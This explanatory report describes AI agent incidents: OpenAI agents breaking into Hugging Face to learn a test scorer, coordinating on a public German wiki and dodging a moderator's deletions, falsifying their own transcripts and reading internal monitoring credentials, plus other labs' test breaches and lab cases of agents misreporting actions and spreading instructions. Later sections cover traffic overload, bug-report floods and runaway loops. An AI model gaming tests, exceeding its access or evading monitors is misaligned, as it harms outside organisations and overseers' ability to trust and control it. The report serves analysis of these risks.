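Accounts date the start of the incident to 8, 9 or 11 July because they count from different events. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when agents reached the internet. Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Those actions come from logs of a separate code sandbox, so they include preparation as well as the break-in.

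The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production servers to 04:38 that day, just under 58 hours before the last recovered action. That interval agrees with Hugging Face's figure of about two and a half days inside its systems.

Agents had also used other people's accounts to write data to Hugging Face on 26 May, during an unrelated research run. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. The May incident shows that OpenAI's agents had used the site as a resource well before anyone there noticed.

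### What the agents reached

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its security system uses AI to sort through alerts. The company then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

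The agents obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read some operational records of searches. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and found nothing wrong when it checked its published software. The agents modified a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service.

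The agents caused actual harm, although they did not destroy the service. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it apologised to its users for any disruption. The agents also used other outsiders' accounts. OpenAI (2026) lists four accounts on four further services, two of which the agents only read.

OpenAI says its customers' data and the operation of its products were unaffected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in separate activity, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. This activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, but it triggered the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to discover its role in the break-in.

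### What the attack was for

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had joined the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the vast majority never joined the board.

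The agents that did join were usually stuck on tasks that could not be completed. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The designers did not make any tasks impossible on purpose.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI said in its first disclosure that they had broken in to get test solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task, so they no longer needed the solutions. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a code and to reject one they had not earned.

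The 700 agents attacked another company to get around a check that, as far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built. If so, they could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

METR also describes agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined it anyway. This is better evidence about behaviour than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the agents wrote it before they acted. However, a model's written reasoning may not include everything that led to an action.

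Agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own.

### How independent the review was

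The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore contained little about the June warning and did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from removals noted in the text.

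METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced its judgement during editing, but it stands by its findings.

In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says that groups such as METR depend on the developer's goodwill for access. He wants dozens of investigators who have no relationship with the company and can take as much time as they need. His criticism is fair, but METR's review contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive, which a reviewer concerned only with pleasing the company probably would not have done. The review's narrow scope is a bigger weakness, because it left OpenAI's own account as the main source on why the June alert did not stop the test.

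### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 24 May 2026, agents began posting lists of links there. A moderator noticed the lists on 2 June and removed them.

According to Willison, activity then surged on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. By 19 June, they had detected that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began creating backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

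The agents used the wiki to share test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. They also discussed how to attack the wiki and pose as its moderators. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. The longer period probably includes test posts that agents made on a different wiki, starting on 11 May.

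Nobody outside OpenAI connected the edits with the company until late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, found the edits while searching the web for signs of agents acting out of bounds. They had no access to OpenAI's records. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. This was weak evidence, since anyone can choose a name or rent a server. OpenAI confirmed the episode after Reuters reported it on 4 September. It appears to have happened during tests or training.

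OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and a person decided that the test could continue. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* therefore goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have never found such a breakout through automated detection. The claim does seem true of the wiki, although somebody at OpenAI may have learned of the activity early. The outside researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. If staff shut the agents down on 22 June, they knew about the problem almost three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

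### Security incident or misalignment

OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until the press had reported it. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it considered the episode "an instance of misalignment" (a failure to do what people intend), similar to others it had already described. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident, so it notified the victim and published an account.

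This distinction has some merit. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to break in, and there is no sign that they took anything confidential. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the two cases differ. It disputes OpenAI's further claim that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, on the grounds that the company had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

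An incident can be labelled both "misalignment" and a "security incident", because the first term describes why the agents acted as they did and the second describes what happened to somebody else's system. Both plainly apply to the Hugging Face incident. The cause made little difference to the wiki's moderator, who spent time deleting thousands of unwanted pages while agents worked around the deletions.

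The OECD defines an incident by the harm it causes, not by how a company classifies it. Its incident monitor entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), classes the episode as an incident because it harmed property and disrupted an online community. That seems right, though the harm was small. The entry's machine-generated summary wrongly dates the events to 2024.

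The label mainly affected who learned of the incident. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denies that its lawyers pressured anyone. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report from the company, but has not confirmed when. Independent researchers found other affected websites within days of the first report, according to Fortune (2026).

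### Notices to more than 100 organisations

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began searching its records for other outside parties its agents had affected. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four of the notified organisations were Australian government bodies. The coverage links the notices to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agents reached the organisations' websites during training and testing, though the public evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's account. A system connected with health insurance is much more sensitive than a dormant wiki, but a notice does not by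 itself show that an agent read anyone's medical or insurance records.

The notices were late because OpenAI sent them after searching past activity. An organisation whose own monitoring had missed an agent could learn of it only when OpenAI found the run, possibly months later. By then, the organisation may have deleted the logs that would show what the agent did. A quick notice with few details would therefore often be more useful than a complete but late one.

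Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expects the work to take months. The most serious case it has found so far is Hugging Face. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but says that some of these cases involved only unintended use of internet access by its models, rather than a break-in.

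By November, California had sued OpenAI over what the state said were 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It has agreed to give four outside evaluators, including METR, access to its internal models and systems. Their work will cover training and safeguards in general, so it will not be an independent check of the notices.

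### Cases at other developers

Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A harmful software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These incidents happened during tests, and the details come from Anthropic. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, but much less is public about what they affected.

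A misconfigured test by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers, led to a real break-in. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI's models they had no internet access and asked them to attack an invented target. The environment was connected to the internet, and the target's invented name happened to belong to a real website. A model broke into that website through a basic security weakness, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

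Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July, and affected outsiders received notices. It has found no effects beyond the site's own data. Other developers' models were involved in related incidents in the same environment. All of this happened in a test, and the account comes from the companies involved.

### Poor containment or bad behaviour

Containment, meaning the measures that keep an agent inside its test environment, failed or was incomplete in all of these cases almost by definition, so that alone is weak evidence about the model. Two other facts are more informative: whether the agent had to overcome a barrier, and whether it had reason to think that the target was real and off limits.

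Poor containment explains most of Irregular's case. The model did not break through any barrier to reach the internet, and its instructions gave it good reason to think the website was simulated. A human tester with the same instructions might have made the same mistake. A better model might have noticed signs that the site was real, but the simplest remedy is to disconnect the test from the internet and choose a name that nobody owns.

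Anthropic's cases may be similar, since the company also blames misconfigured tests. A misconfiguration explains how a model reached a real system, but it does not show whether the model would have stopped if it had known the system was real. AISI's follow-up test gives reason to doubt that it would have, because Mythos 5 kept attacking a real maintainer at the same rate after being told the person was real.

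The instructions for AISI's original test named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet access AISI had given them. This gap makes OpenAI's two cases in that test fairly mild. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and placed attack material on a public server, but the set-up did not work. Pressuring the volunteer maintainer is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding of the rules.

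The wiki case involved both problems. OpenAI failed to keep its agents from posting on a public site, and the site had no barrier to stop them. But making backup copies to survive a moderator's deletions was a choice, because the deletions showed that the moderator did not want the pages there. For the Australian agencies, too little is public to say which explanation fits better.

The Hugging Face incident provides the strongest evidence of bad behaviour by the agents. They overcame barriers at two companies, and some recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded related behaviour. But the containment failures were serious too. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another could communicate through a shared service, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that the agents had taken control of that service.

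In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and software from its commercial products, and their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the behaviour depends on the agents' set-up and that ordinary users face a much lower risk than the July tests would imply. However, the result comes from the company itself, and even a low rate may be too high when agents share discoveries, as they did on the board that a single agent started and about 1,200 eventually joined.

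Isolating an agent from the internet is a sensible precaution for dangerous tests. It is less useful outside the laboratory, where an agent that books travel or fixes websites needs internet access, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates, with hindsight, that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June had already come two weeks before the break-in.

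## Excess traffic, submissions and cost

A few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services by using it too heavily. Agents can cause this kind of disruption even when a user who checked each action separately would find nothing wrong. A single page request, bug report or extra attempt at a failing test does almost no harm, but large numbers of them can use up a server's capacity, a volunteer's time or a customer's money.

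### Telling crawlers from agents

Most published measurements of machine traffic are about crawlers, programs that copy large parts of the web, often to collect training data for AI models. An agent, by contrast, visits a site to do a task for a user. The clinic's agent, for example, might look up a bus timetable for a patient. A website may want to slow down crawlers but still serve the agent, since it is acting for a customer.

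The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs copying images for AI models (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that cost the most to serve, which is over three times as much expensive traffic per page view as people generated. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but crawlers also request obscure pages, which cost more to serve because they have to come from a main data centre.

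This leaves less spare capacity for surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a 90-minute video of his 1980 presidential debate from Wikimedia's servers. Network traffic doubled, some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues argue that Wikimedia would normally have coped with this surge.

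Smaller institutions have similar problems but fewer engineers to deal with them. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found that bots were disrupting many, though not all, online museum and archive collections. The bots tended to arrive in bursts, and most institutions didn't notice them until the bots disrupted their websites.

None of these figures separates agents from crawlers. Mueller and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the collection of training data "and other use cases", which could include agents. A server can record a request's source and the name the program gives, but Petrillo and Müller point out in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that anyone can use another bot's name. Even separating bots from people is difficult. Wikimedia recorded a jump in visits over two months, then updated its bot detection and attributed much of the increase to bots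 designed to look human, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*. The Wikimedia data are therefore good evidence about automated traffic in general but weak evidence about agents.

Agents write and test a lot of code on GitHub, and in April GitHub (2026) named them as the main driver of its growth. GitHub had started a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February it had decided that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. According to *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026), one reason is that a single code upload can set off thousands of requests from automatic tests and security scans. GitHub added 4 million processor cores in 2026.

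The exact size of the growth is uncertain. Kumari reports 7.38 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier, which implies well over a billion in September 2025 alone. But Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, put the total for all of 2025 at 1 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026). The two counts presumably include different things. The number of times GitHub ran automated workflows, such as tests, may be a better measure of load because each run uses computing power. There were 3.26 billion runs in September 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

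### What happens when a server is nearly full

If a server can handle an average of 100 requests a second, a standard queueing model gives a mean response time of 1/(100 − load) seconds, where load is the number of requests arriving each second. The mean is 50 milliseconds at 80 requests a second and 200 milliseconds at 95, so about 19% more traffic makes responses take four times as long on average. This happens because requests arrive at irregular intervals, and a nearly full server has little spare time to clear the queue that builds up when many arrive at once.

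Retries make this worse. If 15% of requests fail and the programs that sent them always try again, the server receives the original 80 requests a second, then 12 retries, then 1.8 retries of those, and so on. The total is 80/0.85, or about 94 requests a second, and the response time rises to about 170 milliseconds. Because some requests need several attempts, the average time to a successful answer is 200 milliseconds, not counting any pause before a retry. If 20% of requests fail, the load reaches 100 requests a second and the queue grows without limit.

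The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that the time needed to handle them follows an exponential distribution, and that one server takes them in order from a queue of unlimited length. It also assumes that a failed request takes as much work as a successful one, that retries are spread out like new requests, and that the failure rate stays the same however busy the server is. The last assumption is too optimistic, because real programs often give up on a slow request and send it again, so slow responses cause retries, which slow responses further.

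An agent can add a second layer of retries. If a tool makes up to three attempts before it reports an error, and the model calls the tool up to three times, one failed step can produce nine requests. Retrying is reasonable at each layer, since a temporary fault often disappears on the second attempt.

GitHub had an outage on 17 August 2026 that lasted more than seven and a half hours. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), traffic reached a new peak and an important component in one data centre failed to scale with it. In its monthly availability report, GitHub (2026) adds that requests backed up and users could no longer log in reliably. Most services recovered the same day, but errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, caused users' software to retry requests in a loop. The newsletter Main Branch traces the loop to a bug in the code editor VS Code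 and reports that traffic to the affected service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

GitHub confirms the outage, which happened in ordinary use, but the agents' share of the load is unknown. GitHub attributes the pressure to growth in commits without separating agents' commits from people's. The retry loop came from a programming error, not from an agent's decision to keep trying. Heavy use also doesn't explain every failure on the site. GitHub attributed an overload of its search system on 27 April to a likely botnet attack, in which someone directs many hijacked computers at one target. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* fairly challenges GitHub's explanation by asking why AI traffic broke GitHub and not other companies' services. GitHub acknowledges that traffic growth does not excuse the outages, because it failed to expand critical parts of its system in time.

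### Floods of bug reports and code

AI has made it much easier to write a bug report or propose a change to a program, but someone still has to check whether the bug is real or the change is safe. @IT's Japanese article *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026) reports that GitHub compared machine-written submissions to a denial-of-service attack on human attention. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, someone sends a server so many requests that it cannot serve anyone else.

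The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. In 2019, the project began paying people who found security flaws in it. By mid-2025 it was receiving about two security reports a week, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a blog post by its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. About 20% of the reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text, and about 5% described a genuine flaw. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes him as saying that the false reports took a serious mental toll and sometimes took a long time to disprove.

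The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. By July 2025, it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, or about $1,100 each. Ending the payments removed one reason to send in worthless reports, but it also took a reward away from people who did useful work, some of them with AI. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai cites Stenberg's statement that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

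The project then moved its reporting to GitHub, found that this did not work well enough, and returned to its previous platform, HackerOne, in March. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that submissions doubled again, but the share describing real flaws returned to about 15–16%. Nearly every report now involved AI, and worthless reports were no longer a problem. It is hard to know how much ending the payments helped, because AI models were also getting better at finding flaws.

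Better reports did not reduce the work of handling them. According to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day by May 2026, four to five times the 2024 rate. At seven reports a week, with 15% genuine, the project would have about one real flaw to fix each week, compared with one every ten weeks in mid-2025. It would also have to rule out six others each week, up from about two. If each report took four hours to check, checking alone would take 28 hours a week instead of 8. Many of the other reports still have some value. In his weekly note of 11 April, Stenberg wrote that one of the seven reports he received was confirmed and that the rest often concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

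The curl project therefore decided to accept no security reports, including by email, from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026* (2026). A pause gives volunteers a rest, but if reports had continued at the May rate, about five genuine flaws would have had to wait. Stenberg worries that attackers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before a project has fixed them.

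All of this happened in ordinary use and comes from the maintainer's account. It is unclear how much of it involved agents, because curl's figures do not separate reports that a person wrote with a chatbot from those where an agent found the flaw and submitted the report alone. Both kinds take the maintainer the same time to check.

Code contributions have grown even faster. Agents opened about 4 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish article relaying reporting by The Information. @IT reports that in September 2026, developers merged 90% of pull requests involving agents within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. The rate for those involving agents had been 83% in February.

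This is good evidence that developers want much of the code, but it may not show much about whether volunteers want it from strangers. For many of the pull requests, the person running the agent probably also approved the result. A merge also does not prove that anyone read the code. Some projects are trying to make the sender do some of the checking. Matplotlib, for example, requires a human who understands each contribution to vouch for it. An honest beginner can meet that requirement with some effort, but the maintainers have to take the sender's word that they understand the code.

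### Runaway loops and their cost

An agent that keeps finding something else to try can go on indefinitely. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a test that is failing because a password has expired. The agent changes the code, runs the test, sees it fail and changes the code again. Each change looks reasonable given the latest error message, but no change to the code can make the test pass.

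The cost grows faster than the number of attempts, because the harness sends the whole history back to the model each time. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 200,000 on the hundredth. The total after *n* turns is 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1). A run of 100 turns therefore processes 10.1 million input tokens, and a run of 400 turns processes about 160 million, nearly sixteen times as many.

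At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, those runs would cost about $30 and $481. AI companies commonly charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which they call caching. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the runs would cost about $3.60 and $50 before counting the model's output, and the longer run would still cost about fourteen times as much.

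Compaction also limits the growth. If the harness replaced the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever the history reached 180,000 tokens, the run of 400 turns would process about 36 million tokens instead of 160 million, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries. But compaction can make a loop harder to escape if the summary leaves out what the agent has already tried.

At these prices, the cost of a single run is an annoyance. It becomes serious when an agent starts many subagents, each turn adds far more text, or the tools cost money to use. Fifty subagents that each ran for 400 turns without caching would cost about $24,000.

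*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists runaway use of computing power among the ways agents fail. Its example, a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls, is hypothetical, so it shows how a runaway bill could arise but not how common such bills are. A runaway bill usually concerns one customer and one AI company, and neither has much reason to publicise it. Some companies may also find it hard to tell a runaway loop from deliberate heavy use, such as the "tokenmaxxing" described by DonanımHaber, in which engineers compete on internal leaderboards to use the most tokens.

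### Limits and the people they affect

In March 2026, Wikimedia began to rate-limit its APIs, restricting how many requests a user can make in a given time. It started with low limits for programs that did not identify themselves, which made about 33% of all requests, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). Programs that identify themselves get higher limits, and bots approved by the volunteer community are exempt, but Wikimedia still expected the limits to affect a small number of volunteers' tools.

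Download limits can greatly slow honest users. In a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia volunteer HaeB quotes an April 2025 rule that limits downloads of media files to 25 megabits a second. Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media library, then held 144 million files. If the average file was 4 megabytes, a researcher who followed the rule would need almost six years to download them all. Wikimedia offered no bulk download of these files at the time, although a staff member replied that it was considering one.

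API limits low enough to contain a faulty agent can also interrupt a useful one. Peter Steinberger, the founder of OpenClaw, complained that his team kept reaching GitHub's API limits and that the system was not designed for agents, according to DonanımHaber.

Limits on each user do not control the total either. If 100 agents each send one request a second, the server in the earlier example is full even though every agent keeps to a limit of one. The operator also needs a way to reduce all incoming work when the system is under strain. GitHub had no automatic control of this kind for its workflow service on 26 August 2026, when a burst of activity overloaded a database. Staff had to slow incoming work by hand, and at first they set the limit too high to protect the database. GitHub is now adding an automatic control. Such a control delays everyone's work while it is active, including that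 of people who did not cause the overload.

GitHub is also limiting retries between its own services. In the queue example, allowing only one retry would reduce the load from 94 requests a second to 92 and the response time from about 170 milliseconds to 125, but 2.25% of requests would fail twice and return an error. Limiting retries is usually worthwhile despite these errors, particularly if programs also wait longer after each failure and vary the wait so that they don't all retry at the same time.

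A spending cap is the most dependable way to protect the customer's own money, provided that the AI company or the harness enforces it. Telling the model to spend no more than $50 is less dependable, because the model may not have a running total of what it has spent. The right cap is hard to choose. With the figures above, a cap of 20 million tokens would stop an agent after 140 turns. That would save most of the cost of a 400-turn loop, but it would also stop a legitimate job that needed 150 turns, perhaps after the agent had moved half of a company's files. If the cap applies to a whole company, one runaway agent can use it up and stop everyone else's agents. A warning well before the cap is reached gives someone time to check the job and raise the cap if the work is worthwhile.

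A harness can end a run for lack of progress instead of cost, for example after ten identical calls or three failed tests in a row. The first rule misses an agent that changes its command slightly each time, and the second can end a difficult repair just before it succeeds. Pausing to ask the user is less wasteful than ending the run, but an agent working overnight may wait until morning for a reply.

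Requiring agents to identify themselves would let a website treat them differently from crawlers and people. Without identification, measures against one group easily affect another. After blocking a burst of abnormal traffic in June, GitHub (2026) began considering changes to addresses shared by automated programs and people who are not logged in. Identification also helps when an agent overloads a service by accident. Chocron and colleagues describe a hypothetical price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's API, leaving that company with a record of the requests but nobody to contact. A name alone is easy to fake, so a website has to require an account or other proof of identity, which takes some access away from people who want to read anonymously. Wikimedia's higher limits at least give honest operators a reason to identify themselves.

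Charging for access makes heavy users pay for the load they create. GitHub's subscriptions are mostly priced per person, which works poorly when one person runs dozens of agents. Charging per request would fix that, but it could be expensive for a small free project that runs many automated tests. Wikimedia keeps its content free and sells a separate service, Wikimedia Enterprise, to companies that need large amounts of it. HaeB pointed out that in April 2025 this service did not appear to offer the media files that crawlers were downloading, so companies could not have paid for them. Müller replied that bots were also copying material that Wikimedia already offered through the paid service or as free bulk downloads. She suggested that many companies prefer one tool that works on every website to a special arrangement with each.

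## How failures spread between agents and through markets

A request limit or spending cap can contain one agent, but it does much less when agents act on one another's output or when thousands make the same mistake at once. A failure can spread because one agent passes an error to the next as fact, agents react to each other, or many agents share a weakness. Experiments have tested small groups of agents, while claims about large groups come mostly from mathematical models. The best-documented market crash involving interacting programs happened in 2010, long before anyone built agents on language models.

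### An error passed on as fact

Suppose the clinic divides its rescheduling among three agents. The first reads the calendar and lists the patients to move, the second finds free slots, and the third writes the emails. If the first agent opens the wrong branch's calendar, the second could catch the error only by repeating the first agent's work, and the clinic divided the task to avoid that repetition.

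Small error rates add up over a long chain. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects errors, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 90%.

The 37% depends heavily on both conditions. A check that catches and repairs nine out of ten errors would raise it to about 90%. Errors can also cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 90% of its runs, but misreads the task in the other 10% and then fails one step in ten. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time on average, yet about 90% of runs contain no error. The 37% is therefore not a forecast for any real agent, and an average success rate per step is of little use for predicting performance on long tasks unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

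*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a classification of how groups of agents fail, based on close analysis of records from 150 real runs. MAST contains 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and failures to check the work. The paper also presented a collection of more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The study found that using several agents often brought only minimal gains on popular benchmarks.

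*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the MAST study's conclusion that better models alone will not fix all of these failures, because even capable individuals can fail badly in a poorly organised group. That seems right when the failure comes from a missing check, since changing the model does not add the check. But models have improved a lot since 2025, so the study's runs are a poor guide to how often each failure happens now.

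An unchecked error can seem more credible as it passes between agents. In a newer experiment, reported in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of agents had to settle on a probability. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence they received had any substance. In another, the agents criticised each other's answers, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Adding a reviewer may therefore help in one arrangement and do harm in another. These are individual cases from a test, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

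*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how messages between agents go wrong, partly so that a monitor could catch a failing run early. It uses only multi-round runs that ended in a wrong answer. These runs can show what failures look like, but designing a good alarm also requires knowing how often the same problems occur in successful runs. For example, if agents ignored another agent's message in 60% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones, an alarm for ignored messages would be nearly useless. The paper's stated limitations include the omission of problems in correct runs and the use of language models for some of the classifying.

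### Six agents in a laboratory

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents much more freedom. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord and run commands without restriction. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail, which produced 11 case studies. These are the researchers' own accounts of a test. They wanted to show that certain failures were possible and did not try to estimate how often they happen.

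One agent, Ash, told a researcher that it had deleted an email containing a secret. But it had only reset its email program, and its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. Shapira and colleagues point out that a false report like this is worse than a chatbot's wrong answer, because people and other programs may base later decisions on it.

Agents can also confirm each other's mistakes. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused to co-operate, which was the right result. But they checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts reported stolen, and accepted its reply as proof. They then treated each other's agreement as extra confirmation, although it added little because both relied on the same evidence. If the account really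 had been stolen, the thief could have given the same reply and both agents would have believed it.

Instructions can also spread between agents. In one attack, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. Ash later shared the document with another agent without being asked. A document containing an accidental mistake could spread in the same way.

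Warnings can also spread between agents. When a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. After they read each other's summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. Another attempt to spread harmful instructions failed because the agent decoded the hidden text and refused to pass it on. Cutting off communication between agents would prevent some bad instructions from spreading, but it would also stop these warnings.

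### When agents react to each other

The same researchers tried four times to trap agents in an endless loop. In the first attempt, Ash checked its files for changes and stopped once they were no longer changing. In the second, it left two programs running in the background with no stopping condition. In the third, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code, but it sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

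The fourth attempt produced a loop that lasted at least nine days. A researcher had told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a new question, and they went on to design a co-ordination procedure that nobody had requested. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 18 cents at $3 per million. It took an explicit instruction to start the loop. The agents otherwise tended to ask people for detailed directions, even when their owners had told them to act alone.

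A loop becomes dangerous when each failure causes more than one further failure. Let *R* be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes *R* more, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average total is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The total is 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so a small change in *R* has a much larger effect when *R* is close to 1 than when it is low. If *R* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. In practice, a cascade, such as retries that overload a server, ends when it runs out of agents or somebody stops it.

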